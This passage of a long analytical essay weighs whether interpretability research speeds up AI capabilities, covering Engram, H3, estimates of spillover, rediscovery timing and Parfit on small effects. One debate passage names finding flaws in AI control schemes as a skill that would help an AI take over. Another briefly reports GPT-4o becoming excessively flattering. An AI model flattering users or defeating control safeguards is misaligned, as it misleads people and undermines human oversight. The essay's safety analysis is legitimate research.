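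They therefore gave the model an actual lookup table. Engram uses the last few words to look up a stored entry, and a gate controls how much the entry is used in the current context. Each lookup takes about the same amount of computation however large the table is. To make the comparison fair, the team kept the total parameter count and the compute per word constant. They moved parameters to the table from the experts of a mixture-of-experts model, a design in which only a few specialised parts are active for each word. Moving 20 to 25 percent of the inactive parameters gave the best results.

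At 27 billion parameters, the model with Engram outscored the one without it by 3.4 points on MMLU, 5.0 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, 3.0 on a programming test and 2.4 on a mathematics test. On a test that requires finding several facts in a long text, it scored 97.0, compared with 84.2 for the model without Engram. The gains in reasoning needed an explanation, because a table might have helped only with factual knowledge.

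Cheng and colleagues used interpretability tools for this, including the logit lens, which shows what a model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. A blogger called nostalgebraist published the method in 2020. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the early layers no longer had to reconstruct fixed phrases, which left more of the network free for reasoning.

Engram is better evidence for a high *w* than H3 because the gains are broader and the model is ten times as large. Interpretability also helped both to identify the waste and to explain the result. But designers of language models had used tables of short word sequences for decades, and several recent teams had added them to transformers for other reasons. The experiments were also much smaller than a leading model's training run. The case shows that capabilities researchers at a major developer read interpretability research and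 find it useful, which was less clear when Hobbhahn and Chan wrote.

### Which cases count as interpretability

Potts gives a longer list of successes. He writes that in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see which parts of an image a classifier responded to, and used it to find a design with state-of-the-art results. He also credits interpretability with register tokens, extra positions that give image models somewhere to store intermediate results, and with better ways to represent word order.

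Potts uses word order as a counterexample to the Bitter Lesson. Early transformers assigned a fixed code to each position in the text, and scaling alone would not have made this work for very long inputs. Researchers studied what the models had learned and developed schemes that helped make today's long inputs possible. A reply under the H3 post supports his example by listing improved position encodings among the few structural changes that have lasted. Whether this was interpretability research may depend on the definition. The table compares the cases under a narrow definition, which covers work whose main aim is to explain trained models, and under Potts's broad one, which includes informal analysis by anyone.

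| Finding | Who made it | Who used it | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Anthropic's interpretability researchers | Designers of H3, Hyena and Mamba | Yes | Yes |
| How early layers process names | Interpretability researchers | DeepSeek | Yes | Yes |
| Attention sinks | Researchers working on long inputs | OpenAI, Alibaba | Doubtful | Yes |
| Why gated attention works | Alibaba's model developers | Alibaba | No | Yes |
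| Better position encodings | Mostly capabilities researchers | Most developers | No | Yes |

The broad definition credits interpretability with far more capability progress, but it also counts many more people. Suppose 200 specialists have made one unit of progress, and the broad definition raises the totals to 10 units and 4,000 people. Output per person then falls by half, from 1/200 to 1/400 of a unit. Dividing the 10 units by only the 200 specialists would give 1/20 of a unit each, ten times their actual output.

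The broad definition also changes the question by including people who set out to improve capabilities. Alibaba's team was trying to build a better model, so its gains were not spillover. Counting such people as interpretability researchers moves *w* towards 1 simply because they are then in both groups. Only the first two rows clearly matter to whether safety-motivated interpretability speeds up capabilities, though the third may too.

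### A rough estimate of *w*

The hybrids allow a rough calculation. If their new layers give leading developers a 1.2-fold gain in efficiency, that gain is equivalent to 37 days of progress at sixfold growth a year. If a tenth of it is credited to the work on induction heads, that work saved 3.7 days over the four years since H3. With λ at 0.5, the formula for time gained equates this to a 0.5 percent larger capabilities workforce. Dividing that 0.5 percent by the size ratio *s* gives *w*. The table shows the results for three shares of the credit, using the narrow count of 122 interpretability researchers.

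| Share of the credit | Equivalent growth in workforce | *w*, compared with all machine-learning authors | *w*, compared with frontier laboratory staff | *w*, compared with designers of architectures and training methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 6 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

A tenth seems high for interpretability's share, because many other ideas went into Mamba and the recall task is old. So *w* has probably been well below 1 when the comparison is with staff at frontier laboratories, and even lower with the people who design architectures. Compared with everyone who publishes in machine learning, it may have been around 1. These values are far below what Christiano's and Habryka's estimates imply for RLHF.

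The true value could also be zero, if leading developers don't use such layers or if the layers' designers would have chosen the same tests without the work on induction heads. It could be higher, because the calculation leaves out Engram and anything laboratories haven't published. Anthropic, for example, has one of the largest interpretability teams, and outsiders might not hear if that team's findings improved a Claude model.

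Commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post disagreed about how much pressure Anthropic's interpretability team was under to help with capabilities. One guessed that the pressure was considerable, if only because researchers want to produce work that excites their colleagues. Another expected the team to have almost full control over its research directions.

The little public evidence on how laboratories fix their models suggests that interpretability played a small role until recently. When GPT-4o became excessively flattering in 2025, OpenAI noticed the problem in the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the model's training and standing instructions. Potts writes that, as far as the public knows, the company did not need to find any circuit (a group of components that together perform a task).

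### Why the early record may mislead

A low *w* so far would be less reassuring if interpretability researchers came to understand models far better than they do now, as they hope to. Lucius, Soares and Nanda all expect the field's usefulness for capabilities to grow with that understanding. H3 drew on a finding about one kind of attention head. Someone who could explain most of what a large model computes would have many more chances to notice the kind of waste that motivated Engram.

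Trial and error, the alternative to understanding, may also become more expensive. A commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* agreed that most modern advances had come from people tinkering with architectures to see what helped. But the commenter added that each attempt costs more as models grow, so researchers may start to look for ideas elsewhere, including in interpretability. AI agents counter this trend because they greatly reduce the human labour that small experiments need, though not the compute.

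The cases so far are consistent with a rising *w* but don't establish one. The largest H3 model had 2.7 billion parameters, and the largest Engram model had 27 billion. But language models in general grew over those years, and the few cases here were noticed because they succeeded, so they are weak evidence of a trend. Full understanding of large networks may also never become practical, and simple search may keep producing most of the progress.

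*w* also depends on what interpretability researchers are trying to do. A low *w* is easiest to explain if hardly anyone in the field is trying to improve models, and this could change. Potts wants the field to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement, to have more concrete successes in improving models, and to depend less on AI safety for its purpose. Nanda told Hobbhahn and Chan that he would be sad if improving models became the high-status thing to do in mechanistic interpretability. If the field takes Potts's advice, *w* will probably rise even without better tools, because more researchers will be deliberately working on capabilities.

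## Whether others would have found it anyway

An interpretability finding speeds up capabilities only until someone else would have made the same discovery. A finding is replaceable to the extent that others would soon have made it anyway, and the large size of the capabilities field looks most reassuring on this point. If thousands of people are trying to improve language models, they may soon find whatever a few interpretability researchers come across by accident. But those thousands can also read a published finding and develop it sooner than the small community of safety researchers can.

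### The size of the gain and the wait for rediscovery

Suppose that an interpretability result doubles training efficiency. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, that equals 4.6 months of progress. Suppose also that developers would take 36 months to reach the capability level people worry about if nobody ever made the discovery. If they have it from the start, they take 31.4 months.

If capabilities researchers would have found the same thing six months later, they would have had it long before month 31.4, so they reach the level on the same day either way. The early finding only gives the world better models for those six months. If they would have needed five years, they would have reached the level before finding it, so the early finding brings the date forward by the full 4.6 months.

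| Others would have found it after | Level reached without the early finding | Level reached with it | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 31.4 months | 31.4 months | none |
| 33 months | 33 months | 31.4 months | 1.6 months |
| 5 years | 36 months | 31.4 months | 4.6 months |

The size of a gain hardly matters when others would soon have found it anyway. If they would have found it after six months, even a tenfold gain would not change the date when AI reaches the level of concern. Withholding the result would delay better models by at most six months and would not delay that date.

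### When a head start compounds

The effect in the six-month case is zero because nothing accumulates during the head start. In practice, developers could use their more efficient models for further research. If this makes all other progress 10 percent faster, AI reaches the level of concern about 17 days earlier with a six-month head start. With a five-year head start, it reaches that level 7.5 months earlier instead of 4.6.

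*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 post, gives compounding as one of its main objections to the argument from replaceability. It argues that a small push up an exponential curve can have large consequences later. In one example from the discussion, a discovery attracts $2 billion of extra investment, which grows by 20 percent a year to about $12 billion after ten years.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied that exponential growth alone does not support this. If capability *C* grows in proportion to itself (d*C*/d*t* = *kC*), a push that multiplies *C* by *m* makes the field reach every later level ln *m* / *k* sooner. That time saving is the same however early the push comes, even though the gap in capability keeps growing. Shah also pointed out that the "small" push in the post's graph equaled all the progress the field would make in a third to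 a half of the time left before catastrophe.

Compounding does move the date if growth is faster than exponential. Another commenter suggested hyperbolic growth, where each doubling of capability halves the time remaining. If a given level of capability is three years away, an early doubling means it arrives after 18 months. If others would have found the same improvement six months later, the doubling would have cut the remaining two and a half years to 15 months, and the level would have arrived after 21 months. The early discovery makes it arrive three months sooner, whereas under exponential growth it made no difference. Quick rediscovery is therefore much less reassuring to someone who expects AI to accelerate its own development sharply.

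One commenter guessed that making AI look a year more advanced in 2023 would bring later milestones forward by only half a year, because scaling up investment, building chips and training people also take time. By that rule, the twofold gain would save 2.3 months even if nobody rediscovered it. A researcher at AI Impacts, which studies technological trends, urged some caution about this because, in the group's preliminary data on AI and other technologies, large advances did not seem to change the percentage rate of later progress. If others had usually been about to make the same advance, growth should have slowed after each jump. But the dataset was small, and the group had done no rigorous statistics on it.

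Even if others would certainly have made a finding, making it first saves them the work. *assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* makes a similar point about staff. It argues that safety work that helps an AI company commercially has roughly no impact, because the company would have paid for it anyway. But if a very able employee would have been expensive to replace, the company saves money, which it probably uses mostly to race faster. The time saved by a single finding is tiny. If the finding frees ten of 10,000 capabilities researchers for a year, and λ is 0.5, capabilities progress gains about four hours.

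### Evidence on simultaneous discovery

People have often made the same discovery independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases, including calculus and the telephone, and asked whether inventions were inevitable once the necessary knowledge existed. Robert Merton argued in 1961 that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries credited to one person had a second researcher working toward them, who gave up after reading about the first person's result.

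A list of discoveries that several people made independently cannot show how common such cases are, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. It is also little help in estimating how long each discovery would have been delayed without the first person to make it. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and other scientists mostly ignored them until 1900, when several botanists reported the same regularities within months of each other. The discovery was highly replaceable by then, but Mendel had published it 34 years earlier.

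Activation steering, which came out of interpretability research, changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to the numbers it computes while processing text. According to a discussion under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, two groups developed it at about the same time. One was studying how networks come to have values, and the other drew on research into a model trained on the board game Othello. Either group could have stopped without delaying the method much. But both were studying model internals, so this doesn't show that capabilities researchers would have found it.

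A single interpretability researcher can reasonably defend their work by saying that a colleague would have made the same finding. That defense does not extend to the field as a whole, because without the field the colleague would not have been looking either.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that researchers may also overestimate how quickly others will find an idea that seems obvious to them. Few people work at the cutting edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they faced little market pressure. The post's main example is chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering. According to the post, a small group around AI Dungeon, a text game built on OpenAI's models, knew the technique for a few years before it spread.

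A commenter disputed nearly all of this, arguing that chain-of-thought became popular when models grew capable enough to benefit from it, and that people inside the labs had already discussed it many times. The commenter also said that anyone would try it on math problems, and that the delay had almost no effect on timelines. The two accounts can both be partly right, since some people may have known the technique years early, when models could do little with it. In that case, the relevant delay starts when a discovery becomes useful, which may be long after someone first makes it.

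Chain-of-thought also needs no preparation, since anyone with access to a model can try it in an afternoon. An insight that depends on knowledge of model internals seems harder to find by accident, because someone has to develop the tools and ask the right question first. But capabilities researchers can often reach the same improvement without that insight. Alibaba's team found its best attention gate by trial and error, and several groups added lookup tables to transformers without the motivation behind Engram. These cases suggest that an improvement can be easier for others to find than the explanation that led to it. They aren't evidence about insights that only interpretability could produce, since capabilities researchers wouldn't have found those on their own.

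Others might also never have made the same finding. In replies to commenters, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* doubts that the field was bound to end up with large, general language models. It suggests that if GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not made scaling famous, researchers might have settled on symbolic systems or combinations of small networks. When a finding redirects a whole field in this way, its effect may not be limited by others finding it later.

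### Who uses a published finding first

Once a result is public, the larger field has more people who can develop it. A commenter on the H3 case thought this made interpretability harmful overall. The commenter argued that anyone can use an interpretability advance for capabilities or alignment, but that alignment is harder and has fewer people working on it. In 2023 the commenter knew of only one new alignment method that had come from interpretability (activation steering), but of many more attempts to use interpretability for capabilities.

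The number of groups reading a result can by itself greatly affect how soon one of them uses it. Suppose each group has a 10 percent chance per year of turning the result into something useful. The first use then comes after about five weeks on average if 100 capabilities groups read it, and after two years if five alignment groups do.

One respondent questioned whether an easier problem benefits more from a new insight. Capabilities might be easier because there are many ways to make progress, in which case one more may add nothing. If alignment has very few workable approaches, a single new one could help a lot. This argument is strongest for improvements with many substitutes, such as forms of attention that need less compute, and doesn't apply to an insight that capabilities researchers need and can't replace.

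Using a discovery takes different skills from making it. The H3 paper turned a published finding about induction heads into a test within the year. Making that finding would have required investigating the internal workings of trained transformers. A large field that reads widely but seldom asks such questions will quickly exploit a published result that it would have been slow to find itself. An early finding has its greatest effect in such a field, and the field-size argument does not account for this.

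The commenter proposed aiming interpretability at models' values, because a finding about values gives the larger field less to exploit than a general account of how transformers work. Lawrence Chan objected that ambitious interpretability seeks a general understanding of models and that people shouldn't judge it by whether it solves a particular problem now. But a general understanding is also the easiest kind for capabilities researchers to use.

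### How AI researchers change the wait

AI systems that do research should shorten the wait for rediscovery, but they also shorten the time until AI reaches the level of concern. If they double the pace of everything, a five-year wait for rediscovery falls to two and a half years, the three years to the level of concern fall to 18 months, and the twofold efficiency gain saves 2.3 months instead of 4.6. The early finding still brings that date forward, because AI reaches the level before anyone else makes the discovery.

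The result is different if AI speeds up rediscovery more than it speeds up progress in general. If the five-year wait shrinks to one year while the level of concern stays three years away, for example, the early finding saves no time.

AI agents are most likely to speed up discoveries they can recognise from a test score, such as a change to an attention layer that lowers perplexity. They are less likely to speed up findings that begin with someone noticing something odd inside a model, although agents can examine internals too. So AI labour probably makes ordinary efficiency improvements more replaceable first, and less measurable insights become a larger share of what a small field can contribute.

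### Skills that companies train and skills they neglect

In 2026 a debate on LessWrong applied the same reasoning to a related question, whether safety researchers should deliberately improve the capabilities AI systems would need for alignment research. One of these is conceptual reasoning. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues built three benchmarks to measure it in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026). They were interested in tasks that lack practical empirical feedback and require the kind of argument used in philosophy.

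The post that started the debate opposed such work. It argued that weaknesses such as poor conceptual reasoning and unreliability on tasks where nobody can check the answer hold AI back in both alignment and capabilities research. It also said the other side held three beliefs that are hard to reconcile: that a small group can easily improve these skills, that the skills overlap with general capabilities, and that companies have already found all the easy improvements to general capabilities.

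A participant who works on such reasoning answered with an example in which all three beliefs are true. A speaker of Ainu, which few living people speak, could make language models much better at debating ethics in that language. This skill overlaps heavily with debating ethics in English, but the speaker could do almost nothing to improve the models' English debates because companies already work so hard on those.

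The participant did not worry much about effects on generic capabilities such as AI research, because companies train those directly and a few outsiders can add little. The participant was much more concerned about skills that would help an AI take over but that companies have no particular reason to train. One example is finding flaws in control schemes, the safeguards meant to contain an AI that people cannot trust. Since nobody else is working on such skills, a small group could make a large difference.

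The participant cited their own post, *A simple argument about capabilities externalities versus opportunity costs*, to support the claim that the side effects are small relative to the benefits. In the debate, they argued that an outsider can do little harm but also little good in an area where companies already invest heavily. They considered the opportunity cost, meaning the useful work the outsider could have done elsewhere, a stronger reason to avoid such areas than the risk of speeding up capabilities. An outsider's work has more effect in a neglected area, so its benefits and side effects both deserve more attention there.

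MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)* describes a project that follows a similar rule, in a training programme for safety researchers. It aims to improve AI skills that would be good for the future and that companies' default training probably won't improve much.

The critic's best counterexample was the instruction "let's think step by step", which looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers from a model but helped lead to reasoning models. A technique developed for philosophy might spread in the same way. The participant agreed that techniques often generalise, and so preferred to build datasets and adapt existing methods. Capabilities researchers had often told the participant that, at smaller scales, training on one kind of task doesn't carry over very far.

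This defence only partly fits interpretability. Interpretability findings usually concern how models work in general, so they are closer to a new technique than to a collection of Ainu texts. Others may still have found them anyway, since the participant expected other researchers or a future Claude model to find any training technique that was useful enough. But that prediction depends on how many people or AI systems are studying the relevant questions.

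### The size of the relevant crowd

*Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, another post from 2023, tries to estimate how many others might have found the same result. It starts with perhaps 300,000 people working on AI and 300 on alignment, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. Yet only about 50 papers at the 2022 ICML conference dealt with robustness, a model's ability to cope with unusual inputs, so one good robustness paper would be a fiftieth of the conference's work on it that year. Many of the 50 concerned present-day applications, and the post guesses that the effective number of people working on the kind of robustness relevant to superintelligent AI is only about ten.

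That guess has a large effect on the wait. If *m* groups work on a question and each has a chance *h* of answering it in a given year, then on average

time until rediscovery ≈ 1/(*m* × *h*)

The table uses an invented *h* of 10 percent and the earlier example, in which a twofold gain saves at most 4.6 months and the level of concern is three years away. The last column averages over early and late rediscoveries, assuming the chance stays constant over time.

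| Groups working on the question | Average wait | Expected time gained |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 weeks | practically none |
| 10 | 1 year | 9 days |
| 1 | 10 years | 3.5 months |

The formula does not include researchers who work on other questions. Adding 10,000 of them would make the size ratio *s* much smaller but would not shorten the wait unless some of them switched to this question.

RLHF is the clearest historical example, because Christiano worked on it for alignment before profit-seeking researchers did. *What just happened?* claims more broadly that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing frontier capabilities over the past decade. Much of that role was helping to build frontier models directly, so it is weak evidence about accidental spillover. But it does show that a small group can have a large effect when it takes up a line of work before others see its value.

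A line of research may also have few researchers because there is little to find. Others would then take longer to rediscover a result, but the result would be no more useful, and most questions about model internals may have answers that nobody could use to build a better model. Interpretability also has more researchers than it did in 2023. But for any particular finding, what matters is how many other groups would have investigated the same question before AI reached the level of concern. The total number of capabilities researchers is a poor substitute for that number, and it is most misleading when almost nobody else is working on the question.

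## What the spillover must be compared with

If *w* is low and others would soon have made most of interpretability's discoveries anyway, interpretability accounts for a very small share of capabilities progress. Whether that share is small enough to ignore depends on how much interpretability contributes to safety and how much harm a slight acceleration causes.

### Relative progress

The commenter who called publishing "so good for relative progress" was comparing percentages. In the example of 100 interpretability researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, if *w* is 0.1, one more interpretability researcher increases interpretability effort by 1 percent and capabilities effort by 0.001 percent. With λ at 0.5, the formula for time gained converts that 0.001 percent into about 13 minutes over five years.

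This comparison assumes that 1 percent more interpretability is worth something. A field with one researcher doubles in size when a second joins, even if its work is useless. If interpretability never makes AI safer, there is no benefit to offset even 13 minutes.

Spillover can also reduce the benefit. A critic in the 2023 thread described a recurring pattern in which researchers come to understand a network better, someone uses that understanding to build a larger or more complicated one, and safety researchers are left with a new system they don't understand. If this happens often, 1 percent more interpretability research produces less than 1 percent more understanding of the models that matter.

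The comparison also assumes that percentages of the two fields are comparable. Diminishing returns partly support this, because a small field has more easy ideas left. But if each field's output grows with the square root of its size, the 101st interpretability researcher adds only ten times as much output as the 10,001st capabilities researcher, whereas comparing 1 percent with 0.01 percent would suggest 100 times as much.

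### The ratio of benefit to cost

If 100 people are too few to speed up AI noticeably, they may also be too few to make it noticeably safer. Ignoring diminishing returns, a field half the size does half as much for both safety and capabilities, so the ratio of benefit to harm stays the same.

In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, Shovelain and McKernon (2023) use a group's small share of the field to argue for leaving it. They suspect that commercially minded interpretability researchers vastly outnumber safety-minded ones. If the safety-minded researchers left, the field might hardly change, and they could do a lot of good in another area of safety. Reasoning from a small share can therefore make the harm of either staying or leaving look negligible.

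*Dual-Useness is a Ratio* argues that people should stop sorting research into alignment and capabilities and instead ask how much it contributes to each. RLHF contributes to both, but the post argues that it helps a lot with the alignment companies need to sell a product and not much with the kind that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. The post also says that people who join an AI company to work on alignment tend to look for a project with a good ratio of alignment to capabilities, fail to find one, and settle for one just good enough to justify to their acquaintances. It predicts that people with many ideas will do better than people attached to one, because they can drop the projects with poor ratios.

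The ratio probably varies widely within interpretability. Shovelain and McKernon think it is much safer to work out what an AI values than how it plans, because developers can use findings about planning to make AIs plan better. They also consider explanations for humans much safer than explanations that an AI could use to improve itself.

### Gooen and Shovelain's condition

Shovelain had helped to put this idea into symbols in 2015. Gooen and Shovelain, in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, assumed that artificial general intelligence requires a fixed amount of further research, G_remaining. Making it friendly, so that it has values people would favour, requires another fixed amount, F_remaining. If researchers complete the first before the second, the result is an unfriendly AI. A project that produces F_project units of safety research and G_project units of capability research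 is beneficial only if

G_project / F_project < G_remaining / F_remaining

In their example, 200 units of capability research and 2,000 units of safety research remain, so the limit is 0.1. A project that produces 20 units of safety research and one of capability research leaves 1,980 units of safety research and 199 of capability research. That ratio is 9.95 to 1, slightly better than the original 10 to 1. If the project produces four units of capability research instead, it leaves 1,980 and 196, or 10.1 to 1, which is worse than the original ratio even though the project produced five times as much safety research as capability research.

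The condition does not include the number of researchers. If an interpretability researcher produces one unit of safety research for every *w* units of capability research, their work does good on balance only if *w* is below G_remaining / F_remaining. If that ratio is 0.1, the extra researcher in the illustrative case would do no good on balance, even though they would speed up capabilities by only 13 minutes.

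A commenter on *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* suggested a test that is easier to pass and does depend on the size of the fields. Even if nobody knows what ratio of safety to capability research the world needs, research with a better ratio than the world average improves that average. With McAleese's figures of 600 technical safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, the world produces about 17 units of capability research for each unit of safety research. An interpretability researcher passes the test with any *w* below about 17, so the test allows far more spillover than the field-size argument, which assumes that *w* is at most 1.

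The limits of 0.1 and 17 differ because they assume different amounts of remaining safety work. A single project can change which research finishes first only if the race is close. In a close race, the world is doing safety and capability research in the same proportion as the work that remains, so the two tests give the same limit. If safety needs only 6 percent as much further work as capabilities, the race is already close and the limit is 17. If safety needs ten times as much, 600 safety researchers will finish after 10,000 capability researchers whatever one project does. The race can then become close only if safety research grows enormously, and by that time the limit will have fallen to 0.1.

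So the small size of today's safety field justifies a high *w* only if the field won't have to grow much. Gooen and Shovelain also calculated how much research a single group would have to produce to complete the safety work by itself, assuming that ten units of safety work remain for each unit of capability work. If none of its work helped capabilities, the group would have to produce ten times as much research as all the world's capabilities researchers. If each unit of its safety research also produced 0.05 units of capability research, it would have to produce 20 times as much. This spillover would equal the capability research of the rest of the world.

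The model is crude. Gooen and Shovelain did not define their units precisely, and nobody knows how much research remains. In the comments, a defender of the model said its most controversial assumption, and a "hopefully false" one, is that everything depends on which research finishes first. If each bit of safety research instead reduces the danger a little, the easier test is the right one, because what matters is how much safety research people do before powerful AI arrives.

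Both tests also treat all capability research as harmful. One participant in the discussion of *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* pointed out that Claude Opus 5.5 helps far more with experimental alignment research than Opus 4.1 does. The participant expected ordinary capabilities work to make models better at conceptual alignment research too, as long as they remain about as well aligned as they are now. Some of the spillover would then help safety research, and the limit on *w* would be higher.

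### A tenth of a percent and ten percent

Two commenters under Hobbhahn and Chan's post disagreed about whether side effects of this size matter. Their example was Gwern, a pseudonymous writer whom several deep-learning researchers have named as an influence. One commenter doubted that Gwern explained more than 1 percent, or probably even 0.1 percent, of the variance in capabilities. The other replied that almost no individual explains 0.1 percent, but that norms about what to publish could change the pace of capabilities by about 10 percent. That commenter added that such a change could raise or lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how dangerous AI is.

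Both can be right, because a norm affects many people at once. If 1,000 researchers each change the pace by 0.01 percent, a norm that all of them follow can change it by 10 percent. The first commenter agreed that publishing norms could substantially affect capabilities, but thought the norms under discussion would also hold back interpretability and do more harm than good.

Shovelain and McKernon quote an anonymous expert who disagrees that individuals matter so little. The expert says that top researchers and engineers "single handedly contribute to large amounts of total progress", and that any marginal slowdown is therefore important.

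We can use the second commenter's figures to estimate how much 13 minutes adds to the risk of extinction. If a 10 percent faster pace adds 0.1 to 1 percentage points to that risk, and smaller changes add proportionally less, the extra interpretability researcher adds between one in 20 million and one in 2 million. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected 400 to 4,000 deaths, which few people would call negligible if a factory caused them.

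High stakes increase the benefit as much as the harm. Suppose that interpretability as a whole lowers the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point and has the same diminishing returns. One more researcher would then lower it by about one in 20,000, which is 100 to 1,000 times the harm. The last column of the table shows how much the whole field must lower the chance of extinction for the extra researcher's benefit to equal the harm.

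| *w* | Time gained by capabilities | Added chance of extinction | Benefit the whole field needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 minutes | 1 in 20 million to 1 in 2 million | 0.001–0.01 percentage points |
| 1 | 2.2 hours | 1 in 2 million to 1 in 200,000 | 0.01–0.1 percentage points |
| 10 | 22 hours | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 20,000 | 0.1–1 percentage points |

If *w* is 0.1, anyone who thinks interpretability has a modest chance of preventing a catastrophe should readily accept the trade. If *w* is 10, the trade is worthwhile only if interpretability is one of the more important safeguards against extinction, which is a demanding standard for research with few demonstrated safety successes.

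Some people would accept a much larger acceleration. One commenter in the thread quoted a scenario in which, five years from now, capabilities are six months further ahead because of interpretability, but everyone can look inside their models fairly easily and does so. Its author preferred this to a world six months behind without the tools. Being six months further ahead after five years requires progress to be 10 percent faster, so on the second commenter's figures the tools would have to lower the chance of extinction by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points.

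### Parfit on small effects

Moral philosophers have long discussed whether tiny effects can be ignored. In "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand wounded, intensely thirsty men in a desert and a thousand people who each have a pint of water. These people can pour their water into a cart, to be taken to the men and shared equally. Each pint gives each man only a thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice. If unnoticeable benefits didn't count, nobody would have a reason to contribute, and the men would get nothing. Parfit concluded that it is a mistake to ignore tiny effects on very large numbers of people.

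He made the same point about harm. A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an unnoticeable amount. The victims end up in severe pain, although no single torturer has made anyone noticeably worse off. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) calls the general difficulty the problem of collective impact. Enough people acting differently could prevent serious harm, yet no single act seems to make a difference.

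Parfit also thought it a mistake to ignore small chances when the stakes are high or the chances recur many times. If nuclear engineers ignored every one-in-a-million daily risk, there would soon be a disaster, because reactors have many components and run for many days. The reactor example fits interpretability better than the drops of water do if a few results account for most of the spillover. Suppose each paper has one chance in 10,000 of bringing capabilities forward by six months. The expected effect of a single paper is then 26 minutes. But at 280 papers a year, the field publishes 1,400 in five years, and the chance that at least one of them has this effect is 13 percent.

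Some philosophers reply that one drop of water makes no difference to anyone's thirst. In *No Free Lunch*, Barnett tried to show that this can't always be true. He imagined 10,000 thirsty travellers, one on each step of a staircase, with one drop of water on the first step, two on the second, and so on. The traveller at the bottom moves to the top, and everyone else moves down a step and loses a drop. If a drop never matters, the traveller who moved to the top is much better off and nobody is worse off, so total suffering has fallen. But each step still has one traveller and the same amount of water as before, so if all the travellers feel thirst in the same way, total suffering can't have changed.

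Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson (2021), in *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, agreed that a drop must sometimes matter, but thought Barnett had concluded too much. His argument shows that at some amount of water one more drop reduces suffering, but not that every drop does. Someone whose drop falls between two such thresholds may not reduce anyone's suffering.

Progress in AI could have thresholds too. If a company starts its large training runs only on Mondays, a gain of 13 minutes will usually leave the start date unchanged, but about once in 775 cases it will bring the run forward by a week. The average gain is still 13 minutes, and a researcher who can't tell which case applies should use the average.

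Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, rejects this kind of appeal to expected consequences. According to the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), he argues that people sometimes know more than the average effect of an act. Someone who knows that a supply chain has large buffers can be confident that one purchase is far from the point where it would change anything. Interpretability researchers seldom know this much about how companies will use their findings. They do when several other groups are about to publish the same result. Parfit gives a similar case, in which someone arrives with a pint of water when the water cart is already full. This person has no reason to add the pint, because it would only make the cart overflow.

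Parfit had argued in the chapter that people must sometimes consider what they do together as a group. He later withdrew this in *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988) and defended judging each act by its own expected effects, with every possible good or bad effect multiplied by its chance. By that standard, a researcher who writes one interpretability paper has to compare 26 minutes with the paper's expected contribution to safety, which may be just as tiny but can't be ignored either. A funder who supports the whole field has to compare about 26 days with the contribution of all 1,400 papers. If the papers are alike and returns don't diminish, the researcher and the funder should reach the same verdict, because both sides of the funder's comparison are 1,400 times larger.
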